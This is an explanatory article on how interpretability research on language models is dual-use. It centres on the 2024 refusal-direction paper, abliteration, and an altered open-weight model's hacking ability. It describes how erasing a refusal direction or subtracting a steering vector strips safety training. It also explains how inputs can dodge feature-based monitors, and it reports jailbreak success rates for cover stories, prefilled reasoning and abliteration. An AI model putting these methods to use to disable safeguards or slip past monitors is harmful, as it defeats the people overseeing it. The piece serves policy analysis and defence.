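# When publishing an AI safety method gives attackers a new exploit

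## How a safety method can serve an attacker

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. It currently focuses mostly on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers look for the internal signs of a harmful request, the mechanism that makes a model refuse one, and ways to change a model's behaviour while it runs. Much of this work is meant to be protective, and researchers publish it so that others can check it and build on it, but people who want to remove a model's protections can also read it.

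AI safety research that can help attackers is dual-use, meaning it is done for a good purpose but can also be directly misused. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the field's techniques "inherently dual-use" and class attacks that draw on published methods as a current risk. How much a publication helps an attacker depends on which parts of the work become public and who has access to the model's internals.

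### Inside a model

A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. For each word or piece of a word, it keeps a list of numbers, several thousand long in a mid-sized model. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. These numbers are the model's activations. They change with the text, unlike the model's weights, which are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards.

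Barez and colleagues explain that the list at any layer equals the starting numbers plus everything the earlier layers have added. Someone with access to the model's internals can therefore add numbers of their own partway through, and the later layers will process them like the rest.

A list of several thousand numbers marks a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and that space has directions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the hypothesis behind most of the methods below, that a concept corresponds to a direction and is more strongly present the further the activations extend along it. If a model has a direction for the sea, a sentence about a storm off Cornwall moves the activations a long way along it, while a sentence about income tax hardly moves them. A defender can measure how far the activations extend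 along a direction for deceit or harmful intent. The evidence supports the hypothesis for some concepts but contradicts the claim that it holds for all of them. Even a direction that works may be only one of several structures that carry a concept. Barez and colleagues give this caution about the refusal direction, whose strength largely determines whether a chat model refuses.

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations to detect something. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability:

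$$P(\text{harmful}) = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the list of the probe's learned multipliers, and $b$ is a constant. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained one such probe for each layer on 3,600 examples. The probes distinguished harmful from harmless examples with accuracy ranging from 76% in the early layers to 93% in later ones. The multipliers $w$ form a direction along which the probe's estimate of harm rises, so anyone who has the probe also has that direction.

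Developers like probes because they take little compute. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) have 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% as many as the Llama model whose activations they read. On three collections of test prompts, they had F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84%. Missed cases and false alarms both lower an F1 score.

The detector outputs a probability, and somebody has to separately choose the threshold above which the system steps in. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. Each developer therefore has to tune the threshold on its own traffic, and two services with the same probe may use different thresholds.

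Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a medical chatbot that flatters its users. When a patient reports having passed out at home, the chatbot recommends going to the hospital, but it gives in when the patient objects that it was probably stress. To correct this, researchers write pairs of statements, one that holds to an honest assessment and one that abandons it. They record the model's activations for both statements in each pair and average the differences to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations as the model writes makes it more likely to stand by its advice. Steering needs no retraining, though vectors built from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks.

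Researchers using probes or steering choose a concept and then look for it. A sparse autoencoder lets them find concepts without choosing them in advance. Single neurons in a model tend to respond to several unrelated things, apparently because the model stores more concepts than it has neurons. The autoencoder is a small network that represents the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary, then tries to reconstruct the activations from those features. People or other models label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to tables and chairs, and another to chemicals used in explosives. A monitor could then halt the model when the explosives feature starts to influence an answer.

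The dictionaries lose some information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced part of GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction from 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. They also report that dictionaries trained on general text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat transcripts have one.

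### Safety training and refusal

After its initial training, a model will continue almost any text, including dangerous text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers usually train it further. People rate the model's answers, and developers train it to give more answers like the ones rated well. In adversarial training, developers also train the model on attempts to trick it, so that it learns to resist them. One result is that the model refuses requests such as those for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is any method that gets a model to do what its safety training forbids. The report finds that jailbreaks succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate.

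Refusal training leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. According to Sharkey and colleagues, recent studies suggest that it mainly makes shallow edits to what a model has already learned, so others may be able to undo it with little effort. A precise account of the refusal mechanism is therefore more sensitive than, say, an account of how a model does arithmetic.

Many developers also place safeguards around the model, such as filters that screen what goes in and what comes out.

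### Who can open a model, and who can repair it

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and edit. Users reach a hosted model only through its developer's servers, using a chat window or a programming interface.

With an open-weight model, every user can read the activations and change the weights. Safeguards outside the model offer little protection because a user who holds the model can switch them off, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable the safeguards. With a hosted model, outsiders normally see only text, while the developer can read the internals, run probes on them and keep the results private.

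After release, a developer can fix or withdraw a model it hosts, but not the copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month, which OpenAI could not have taken back. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a hosting developer can do after release, including monitoring use, revoking access, updating safeguards and withdrawing the model, and notes that the developer can do none of this for a downloaded copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that the developer cannot detect patterns of abuse in such copies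 or trace a misuse to its source.

An early warning about a flaw helps the host of a model more than the developer of an open-weight model. The host can use the time to install one fix for all users. The open-weight developer can improve the next release, but an attacker can keep using the old version.

The two kinds overlap somewhat. Some hosts let customers retrain a model through an interface, and researchers have weakened safeguards that way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers can also study an open-weight model to find flaws in a similar hosted one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that advanced open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, so good stand-ins are available.

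### Three routes from publication to exploit

*Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reviews nearly 70 works that connect interpretability with safety and puts defence against interpretability-based attacks first among the open problems. A publication can lead to such attacks in three ways.

Publishing a safety method can reveal where a model's safeguard is. If researchers show which part of a model produces refusals, an attacker with access to the model knows what to disable, or can look for requests that fail to activate it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) acknowledges that its own method for finding where refusal can be steered is useful to both defenders and attackers. This information is most useful against open-weight models, because attackers can modify them directly.

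Some published safety methods can also be used to produce the opposite effect. If adding a steering vector makes a chatbot stand by its advice, subtracting it makes the chatbot give way sooner. Methods for editing a model's factual knowledge can correct an error or plant one, and the weight edit in *C-ΔΘ* (2026) strengthens refusal when applied in one direction and suppresses it in the other. To use these methods, an attacker must be able to change the model's activations or weights, which users of a hosted chatbot can't do unless the host offers that kind of access.

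A publication can also reveal what a detector looks for. Barez and colleagues give the example of a monitor built on a known set of sparse-autoencoder features. Attackers who know which features the monitor checks can write inputs that don't activate them. This can work against hosted models, because the attacker only needs to control the prompt. It is easier if the attacker can also see the detector's scores. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) says its scoring tool, which measures the depth of a model's refusals on dangerous biology, could give an adversary feedback on which phrasings get through.

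Releasing a trained probe may help an attacker in three ways. The probe is a detector, its weights show where the model represents harm, and the same weights can serve as a steering vector.

### What an author can release or hold back

A paper usually arrives as a bundle, and its authors can decide about each item separately. Take a probe for harmful requests:

| Part | What it is here | What a reader must do without it |
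|---|---|---|
| Finding | Harmful requests leave a readable trace in the activations | Discover the trace |
| Method | How to train a probe that reads the trace | Devise a way, knowing that one exists |
| Code | The program that carries out the method | Write it from the description |
| Data | The harmful and harmless example prompts | Collect or write a similar set |
| Computed vectors | The direction of the trace in one particular model | Run the method on that model |
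| Trained detector and threshold | The working probe and the score at which it blocks | Train a similar probe and guess the setting |

The lower rows are more specific to one model or service than the upper ones, but what they reveal can carry over to related models. *Linear Probes Transfer* tested probes in four model families and found that a probe trained on a base model was about as accurate on two models derived from it, even though the relevant direction had turned by up to 35 degrees. An attacker can therefore use a detector released for one model to learn a good deal about models derived from it.

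Withholding a lower row also protects less once the upper rows are public and the model is open-weight, because a competent reader can regenerate the vectors. Doing so still takes labour and skill. It is much harder for a hosted model, because the reader doesn't have the activations.

Some researchers publish part of their work and restrict or withhold the rest. *BioRefusalAudit* makes its findings public but requires a signed attestation for access to its most sensitive test content, and its licence prohibits harmful use. The public files for *C-ΔΘ* cover how to strengthen refusal but omit the components that would most speed up removing it.

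### Uplift

Uplift is what a publication adds to what attackers could already do. AI developers often use the word in their safety policies to mean help from a model. One policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets its limit at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" but doesn't specify how much is material. Developers measure uplift from a model in controlled trials, called uplift studies, where one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without.

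*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) expresses the idea as a ratio, the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the baseline probability. Put a publication in the place of the AI system and the same ratio reads:

$$\text{uplift} = \frac{P(\text{success with the publication})}{P(\text{success with what was already available})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that attackers' chance of success has not changed. However, the ratio does not show the absolute size of an increase. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both give a ratio of 2, but the second produces forty times as many additional successes. The ratio also does not measure saved effort, such as when an attacker who would have succeeded after a month of work now needs only an afternoon.

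How much a published method helps attackers depends on the baseline of what they can already do. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* argues that its uplift is concentrated on unusual model designs, because tools for removing refusal from ordinary ones already circulate. This reasoning is sound for a single paper but can mislead over a series, because each paper raises the baseline against which the next one's uplift is measured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the corresponding point about open-weight model releases, where increases in risk that each look acceptable can add up to a substantial one.

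## The refusal direction: a finding about safety training that could also remove it

In the winter of 2023–24, a small group of researchers set out to explain how chat models refuse harmful requests. Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso ran the experiments in a training programme called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, where Neel Nanda and Wes Gurnee supervised them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues first described the findings in a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), on 27 April. They published the full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), on 17 June, and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted it that year.

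"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports a refusal direction in all 13 open-weight chat models tested. Adding this direction to a model's activations made the model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it made the model answer harmful ones.

### From a circuit to a direction

The group first looked for a refusal circuit, the neurons and other components through which a harmful request leads to a refusal. They found the rough outline of one but learned little from it. In hindsight, they thought this was because safety training seems to nudge a model's activations towards regions that its existing mechanisms already handle, so there may be few new mechanisms to find.

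The researchers turned instead to the signal that the components pass along. They hypothesized that many different harmful requests all raise the same internal signal, which makes the model refuse. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* therefore predicts that erasing the signal should stop the model from refusing, and that injecting it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

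The jailbreak was part of the experiment. Many internal patterns accompany a behaviour without causing it, so researchers usually test for causation by removing the pattern and checking whether the behaviour stops. When the behaviour is a safeguard, a successful test also shows how to disable it. Nanda wrote in the discussion under the post that the group saw the project primarily as interpretability work and wanted to check their understanding of the model's internals by using it on a real task. They could hardly have published their best evidence without also revealing that erasing the direction removes refusal.

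### The direction in two numbers

Suppose a model had only two activations. Harmful requests produce (3, 1) on average and harmless requests produce (1, 1). Subtracting one average from the other gives

$$(3, 1) - (1, 1) = (2, 0)$$

The whole difference is in the first number, so the refusal direction points along the first coordinate. The second number might track something unrelated, such as the length of the request.

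A defender can read the direction to detect harmful requests. Suppose a monitor sets its threshold at 2, halfway between the harmless average of 1 and the harmful average of 3. If a new request produces (2.8, 1.5), the monitor flags it because the first number is above 2. The monitor doesn't use the second number.

A defender can also strengthen refusal by raising the first number. A well-disguised harmful request might produce only (1.6, 1.5) and get an answer, but raising the 1.6 to 3 makes the model refuse. If the defender raises the first number for every request, though, the model will refuse harmless ones as well.

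Someone who wants no refusals can set the first number to zero, so the request at (2.8, 1.5) becomes (0, 1.5). This removes the signal that would lead the model to refuse. The second number is unchanged, so the model keeps whatever that number contributes to a competent answer.

In a real model, the direction usually doesn't line up with any single activation, so the signal is spread across many of them. The group observed that most harmless requests lie close to zero along the direction, rather than at 1 as in the example. This helps the attacker, because erasing the direction barely moves those requests and the model handles them much as before.

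The group showed that they could make the change permanent by editing the model's weights. The edited model runs like any other, so once one person has made the edit, everyone else only has to download the result.

### Tests on 13 models

The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. The forum post had covered ten of them, and the paper added three Llama 2 models. For each model, the group computed the direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests.

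They then gave each model 100 other harmful requests from a public collection with ten categories, including malware, fraud and disinformation. They checked whether each answer contained a stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", and whether a separate safety classifier rated it harmful. The second check matters because a model so badly damaged that it only repeats one word has also stopped refusing, but isn't helping anyone do harm. Erasing the direction sharply reduced refusals across the models, and the classifier rated many of the new answers harmful.

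The group also ran the opposite test. They added the direction while the models processed harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. In one example from the forum post, Gemma 7B refused on ethical grounds to list five books about machine learning. In another, it answered a question about games in education with a warning that they can be addictive. The group picked these examples for fun, but the effect also held in the scored tests.

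To compare their edit with other jailbreaks, they used HarmBench, a standard test that measures how many of a set of harmful requests a model fulfils. Without any jailbreak, the models below fulfilled fewer than one in ten. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* gives these rates for the edited versions:

| Edited model | Success with default system prompt | Success without system prompt |
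|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the conversation begins. Llama 2's default prompt includes explicit instructions to avoid harmful content, and the edited models apparently still followed them. Qwen's default prompt has no such instructions, and removing that prompt made much less difference. The low Llama 2 figures are not reassuring, however, because whoever runs an open-weight model also chooses its system prompt.

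The edit did little damage to the models' other abilities. The group tested the largest model of each family on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics, and scores changed by about 1.5 percentage points at most, sometimes upwards. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell for every model, by between 1 and 3.5 points. The group attributed this to some of the test's questions, about topics such as stereotypes and conspiracy theories, being close to what safety training teaches models to refuse.

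Another finding in the paper was more directly useful to defenders. Some jailbreaks work by attaching a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request, and nobody had a good explanation for why they worked. Arditi and colleagues found that one such string kept the refusal signal from spreading through the model. They examined only that string in one model, so the finding suggests an explanation but doesn't show that it applies generally.

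Later researchers have revised the title's claim that refusal depends on a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two papers from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing, and found that a model can still register a request as harmful while a jailbreak gets it to comply. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals, including cases where the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear, and finds that different kinds of refusal have different directions. However, steering models along each of those directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and wrongly refusing harmless requests. The single direction described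 in 2024 was a simplification, but it was accurate enough to be used to switch off refusal in the models of that time.

### The defensive method it grew out of

In *Representation Engineering*, published half a year before the forum post, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used a similar direction to make a model refuse more reliably. They wanted to know why jailbreaks worked on Vicuna-13B, an open-weight chat model. A jailbreak might make the model represent a harmful request as safe, or the model might still represent the request as harmful and comply anyway.

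Researchers compared the model's activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions and extracted a direction for harmfulness. This direction distinguished new harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy, even when the researchers added jailbreaks. One jailbreak got the model to comply about half the time, and another got it to comply most of the time. The model's activations still represented the harm, so its compliance had to have another cause.

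The team then used the direction as a defence. The simple version added it to every request. A more selective version amplified the harm signal only where the model already showed it. They tried both on 500 new instructions, half of them harmful:

| Condition | Harmful requests refused: no defence / simple / selective | Harmless requests answered: no defence / simple / selective |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 99% / 99% / 99% | 94% / 86% / 88% |
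| Hand-written jailbreak | 65% / 78% / 84% | 98% / 95% / 96% |
| Nonsense-string jailbreak | 16% / 81% / 83% | 98% / 92% / 92% |

The selective defence raised refusals against the nonsense string from 16% to 83%. But it also reduced the share of harmless requests the model answered by 6 percentage points, even with no attack under way.

Another experiment in the same paper contained an attack. Zou and colleagues extracted directions for emotions from Llama 2 Chat 13B and added them while the model processed harmful instructions. The model complied with all 500 instructions when the researchers added happiness, and with none when they added sadness or no emotion. They pointed out that people might exploit this to get round safety training. The paper was about making AI systems more transparent and safer, but from October 2023 it also showed its readers that steering could remove refusals from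 at least one open-weight model.

### The dispute over priority

The April 2024 forum post originally had no section on related work. In comments that a co-author posted for him, Zou objected that the harmfulness experiments had already shown what the post presented as new. He pointed to a demonstration in the code repository for *Representation Engineering*, in which his team had reversed the sign of the direction and got a model to comply with a harmful request. He argued that going from strengthening refusal to removing it took only a minus sign. His team also said they had tried erasing directions and found no substantial benefit over subtracting them. They considered it a serious lapse to leave out the closest earlier experiments, but acknowledged that a forum post has looser standards than a paper.

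Arditi apologised for the missing section, and within days the group had added one that discussed the 2023 experiments at length. They denied duplicating the work. They said the 2023 paper reported using the harmfulness direction to strengthen refusal, but not to remove it. They hadn't known about the demonstration, which covered a single request on a single model. When they tried subtracting their own direction, they couldn't reliably get a model to comply and still write coherent text. They also argued that Zou's direction represented harm rather than refusal, since it gave the same reading whether or not the model went on to refuse.

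This last argument was stronger than the group could have known, because Zhao and colleagues later separated the two directions. But it fit poorly with the post itself, in which Arditi and colleagues had declined to claim that their direction represented refusal. They wrote that it might stand for "harm" or "danger" or something with no name.

Outside commenters tended to think the post's work was new, but to agree with Zou about credit. One had earlier published an attempt to steer a model past its refusals, which made the output too incoherent to be useful. This commenter thought the range of models, the much smaller side effects and the permanent edit were new. Another thought the group had initially handled credit poorly, but that changing an experiment and scaling it up was still original work. Nanda agreed the 2023 paper was highly relevant and promised to cite it, and Zou's side said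 a fair account in the group's paper would settle the matter.

Arditi and colleagues tested the technical disagreement in an appendix. Reversing the sign of their direction got past refusals about as well as erasing it did, but with more side effects. Zou was therefore right that a reversed sign could work. The 2024 group had a cleaner method and had shown that it worked on many models, while the demonstration covered only one.

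The answer also affects how much the paper helped attackers. If Zou's demonstration had already made the method public, the 2024 paper added little risk. But if the 2024 group had found a substantially better method, publishing it gave attackers that improvement too. The group could claim that its method was new and deny that it added risk because it used a different baseline for each claim. It compared the method with earlier steering to show novelty, and with retraining to show that it added no risk.

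### The case for publishing

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* discusses whether publishing the finding was wise. The group argued that people could already remove the safeguards of open-weight models cheaply by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. The developers of every model they tested had also released the version from before safety training. The group thought other researchers and policymakers should know how fragile the safeguards were, especially when deciding whether to release more powerful models openly. In the paper, they estimated that removing refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model took less than $5 of computing. They conceded that their method made removing safeguards slightly easier but didn't think it changed the overall risk of releasing models openly.

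The claim about fine-tuning was true. Yang et al. and Lermen et al. had both reported in 2023 that further training on harmful examples undoes safety training. The group also tested this for an appendix, using 243 examples, and the training took about ten minutes. By 2024 a competent attacker with an open-weight model did not need a new method to remove its safety training.

The new method still saves time and trouble for attackers who would have succeeded without it. Fine-tuning requires a collection of harmful answers and enough hardware to train the model, while the new method needs only harmful and harmless requests and a machine that can run the model. Readers disagreed in 2024 about how much this mattered. One doubted that anyone who simply wanted refusals gone would choose this method over carefully tuned retraining. Another accepted that a cheaper way to remove safeguards was a real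 result, "albeit the opposite of useful", but wanted proper measurements before confidently calling it cheaper.

Nanda has since said that, before publication, he thought anyone who cared enough would fine-tune a model, and that with open-weight models one such person could supply everybody else. The second point is sound because edited models are easy to share, but the first overlooks people who would spend ten minutes getting an unrestricted model but not a weekend training one. The group could have seen this in 2024 from their own report of how little the method required. Many people did take up the method, and Nanda later said he had been wrong about the demand.

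The $5 figure supports both sides, since it is striking evidence that the safeguards were fragile and also shows how little an attacker would have to spend. But it covers only computing. In April 2024 a user still had to understand the method or find someone else's version of it, so the price alone overstates how easy the paper made it for a beginner to remove the safeguards.

The point about earlier versions of the models is weaker than it looks, because those public versions were only a partial substitute for the edited chat models. A model from before safety training usually hasn't been trained as an assistant either, so getting useful instructions out of it takes some skill. The edited models kept their assistant training and, on the group's own benchmarks, nearly all of their ability, so an attacker who could choose would want one of them.

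The risk of publishing also depended on how dangerous the models were. Nanda wrote under the post that he didn't think current models could help terrorists make better biological weapons, though he expected later ones would. That was a reasonable view in April 2024, and it made the immediate stakes low. But the method would stay public as models improved. The group said they weren't certain it would work on future models, which developers might train differently. They were hoping those models would be more robust, but in 2024 they had no evidence for this.

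Their best argument was that people ought to know about the fragility. Governments and companies were then deciding how freely to release model weights, and developers were citing safety training as a protection when a few dollars could undo it. The fine-tuning papers had already given the same warning, so if the group was right that everybody knew, their own warning added less. But they also explained the fragility by showing that refusal in 13 models from five families depended on one simple structure, which gave defenders something specific to strengthen or spread out.

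Warning the developers first would have protected little, since people had already downloaded the models. But the group could have published the finding, the method and the test results without the working demonstration that readers could run from the forum post. The passage on ethics discusses whether to disclose the method but not whether to release the demonstration with it. The finding and test results would have been enough to argue that safety training is fragile. A capable programmer could have rebuilt the demonstration from the description, so leaving it out would mainly have slowed down people who couldn't write the program themselves.

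## What the refusal paper changed for attackers and defenders

Soon after the April 2024 forum post, people who couldn't write the program themselves could use code written by others. Somebody outside the group coined the name abliteration for a variant of the method, and other people wrote tutorials and software libraries. As Nanda understood it, the variant removes the refusal direction and then trains the model a little further to repair any damage. Developers now also offer tools that remove a model's refusals, and their users need to know very little about how refusal works.

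### Thousands of altered models

Many of the altered models are on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. In a later comment under the forum post, Nanda pointed to a list of more than 2,000 abliterated models there. In July 2026 the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or something similar, Stokel-Walker reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

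The 6,500 figure counts uploads, so one altered model uploaded in three formats can add three to the total. Some of the 6,500 may owe nothing to the 2024 paper, because the tag "uncensored" can also cover models that people fine-tuned without looking for a refusal direction. Nanda's list covered only abliterated models, which is a reason not to read the difference between 2,000 and 6,500 as growth. The count also misses altered models without these tags and any that people keep private. It doesn't show how many people run the models or what they do with them.

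Nanda at first said he didn't know why people preferred the edit to fine-tuning. In a later retrospective, he guessed that it was easier and cheaper, and that good libraries and tutorials had helped, especially among open-source users with little computing power. If he is right, a good part of the uplift came from tools and tutorials that other people based on the paper.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is unclear whether this covers most altered models, because a model with its refusals removed wasn't necessarily designed for any of those purposes. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down an altered model whose uploader had marketed it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another altered version of the same model, which anyone could download after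 accepting some conditions. Other models advertised for cyberattacks also stayed up, including one whose makers say it has produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the platform was "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but free mass distribution also supplies people who couldn't or wouldn't. A platform can still take down the copies that make the 2024 paper's method effortless, though nobody can withdraw the paper itself. A takedown won't reach copies that people have already downloaded, so it would mostly add inconvenience. That inconvenience seems to matter, if Nanda is right about why the method caught on.

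### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

For the first two years, the altered models were not much use for serious attacks because the original models weren't capable enough. That changed in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI).

Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws in software. The model also became better than the company expected at writing exploits, programs that use such flaws to break in. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports Z.ai's own result of 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing against hardened software, up from 24.4% for the previous version, GLM-5.2.

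When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the model once the weights were public. It published them on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

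Vonk writes in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) that modified versions were online within days. The delay could still have helped, because any flaw that a partner found and got repaired before 28 August stays repaired whatever happens to the model. But stronger refusals protect only until somebody removes them, and removing them from GLM-5.3 took less time than Z.ai had spent adding them.

By 8 September, a start-up was selling access to an altered copy of GLM-5.3. The model is too large for a home computer and needs data-centre hardware, which ought to have kept altered copies out of most people's hands. But the company runs the model on its own servers, so customers need neither the hardware nor the skill to make the edit. famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the start-up doesn't require standard identity checks and, for regular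 access, stores neither prompts nor answers. This protects customers doing confidential security work, but it could also leave investigators with little evidence after a misuse. The company still blocks content about self-harm and sexual content involving children, so it could block other things too but has chosen not to.

The start-up says much of the early demand comes from testing AI agents like those that banks and other large firms deploy. Testers want a model that will try to trick an agent into unauthorised actions, which ordinary models often decline to do. This is a legitimate use, and the start-up's account is rare evidence about who wants these models, though it comes from the company selling them.

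### What GLM-5.3 can do

Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. It compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced five months earlier and restricted to trusted defenders because of the model's skill at writing exploits. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the company concludes that GLM-5.3 has similarly strong abilities and that Z.ai released it "without meaningful safeguards".

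According to Vonk's account of the report, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On 100 tasks that required hijacking an open-source program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, scored zero.

In a less formal test, a researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer.

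The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published an assessment on 17 September. CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", but put it about four months behind the best American models. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best American model scored 100%. On ExploitGym, a related test, the scores were 9.4% and 44.4%. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits in single attempts, so CAISI's scores aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

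The two assessments agree more than their tone suggests. Anthropic found GLM-5.3 nearly level with a model that was about four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Earlier measurements point to a similar gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, from June, about as skilled at hacking as a Claude model from February. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

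Vonk points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. But tests by others support the main finding. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks, and the model completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

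### How much abliteration added

GLM-5.3 refuses direct requests to attack a critical system. Anthropic tried three ways to get around this in a simulated setting, with 50 attempts per variant. With a cover story about an authorised security exercise, the model complied 64% of the time. Prefilling the start of its reasoning, as if it had already decided to help, raised this to 92%. Abliteration raised it to 100%.

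These figures give a rough estimate of what abliteration adds for someone who already has the weights. Using compliance instead of success in the uplift ratio gives abliteration a score of about 1.6 (100/64) against the cover story and about 1.1 (100/92) against the written opening. Neither alternative requires changing the weights or depends on the 2024 paper. Most of what an attacker gains from GLM-5.3 therefore comes from the release of a capable model with weak safeguards, and only a small part comes from knowing about the refusal direction.

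But the ratio may understate the value of the altered copy. An attack that takes many steps gives the model many chances to refuse, so the difference between 92% and 100% could determine whether a long attack finishes. People who use an altered copy also don't have to invent a cover story or know that one would help.

Anthropic made the edit to GLM-5.3 itself for about $4,400 of computing and estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The edited model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues had put the cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, about 11 times as many, so size alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, and the two estimates may not cover the same work. A price of $1,200 would put off a curious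 hobbyist but not a criminal group, though neither would have to pay it if someone else had already uploaded the edited model.

The cover story did not work on Claude in the same tests. The other two methods were unavailable because Anthropic's interface doesn't let users write the model's reasoning or access its weights.

The 2024 group had hoped that future models would be more robust. More than two years later, Z.ai knew that GLM-5.3 was dangerous and spent two weeks on safety work before releasing it, but the edit still worked. Z.ai may not have tried any of the defences researchers have designed against such edits, so this case is evidence of what developers do in practice rather than of the best they could do.

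### No attack on the public record

By 6 October 2026, more than five weeks after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert made this point in his newsletter, Interconnects. Lambert thought it weakened the case for banning open models.

Investigators often need more than five weeks to work out how an intrusion happened, and a victim may never learn which model the attacker used. The start-up that keeps no prompts makes tracing an attack even harder. But Lambert's observation counts against the most alarming forecasts, in which a model like this would quickly cause visible damage. The evidence had changed little by November, when Stokel-Walker wrote that the dangers of freely available altered models "aren't hypothetical" but supported this with Anthropic's laboratory tests, not an attack.

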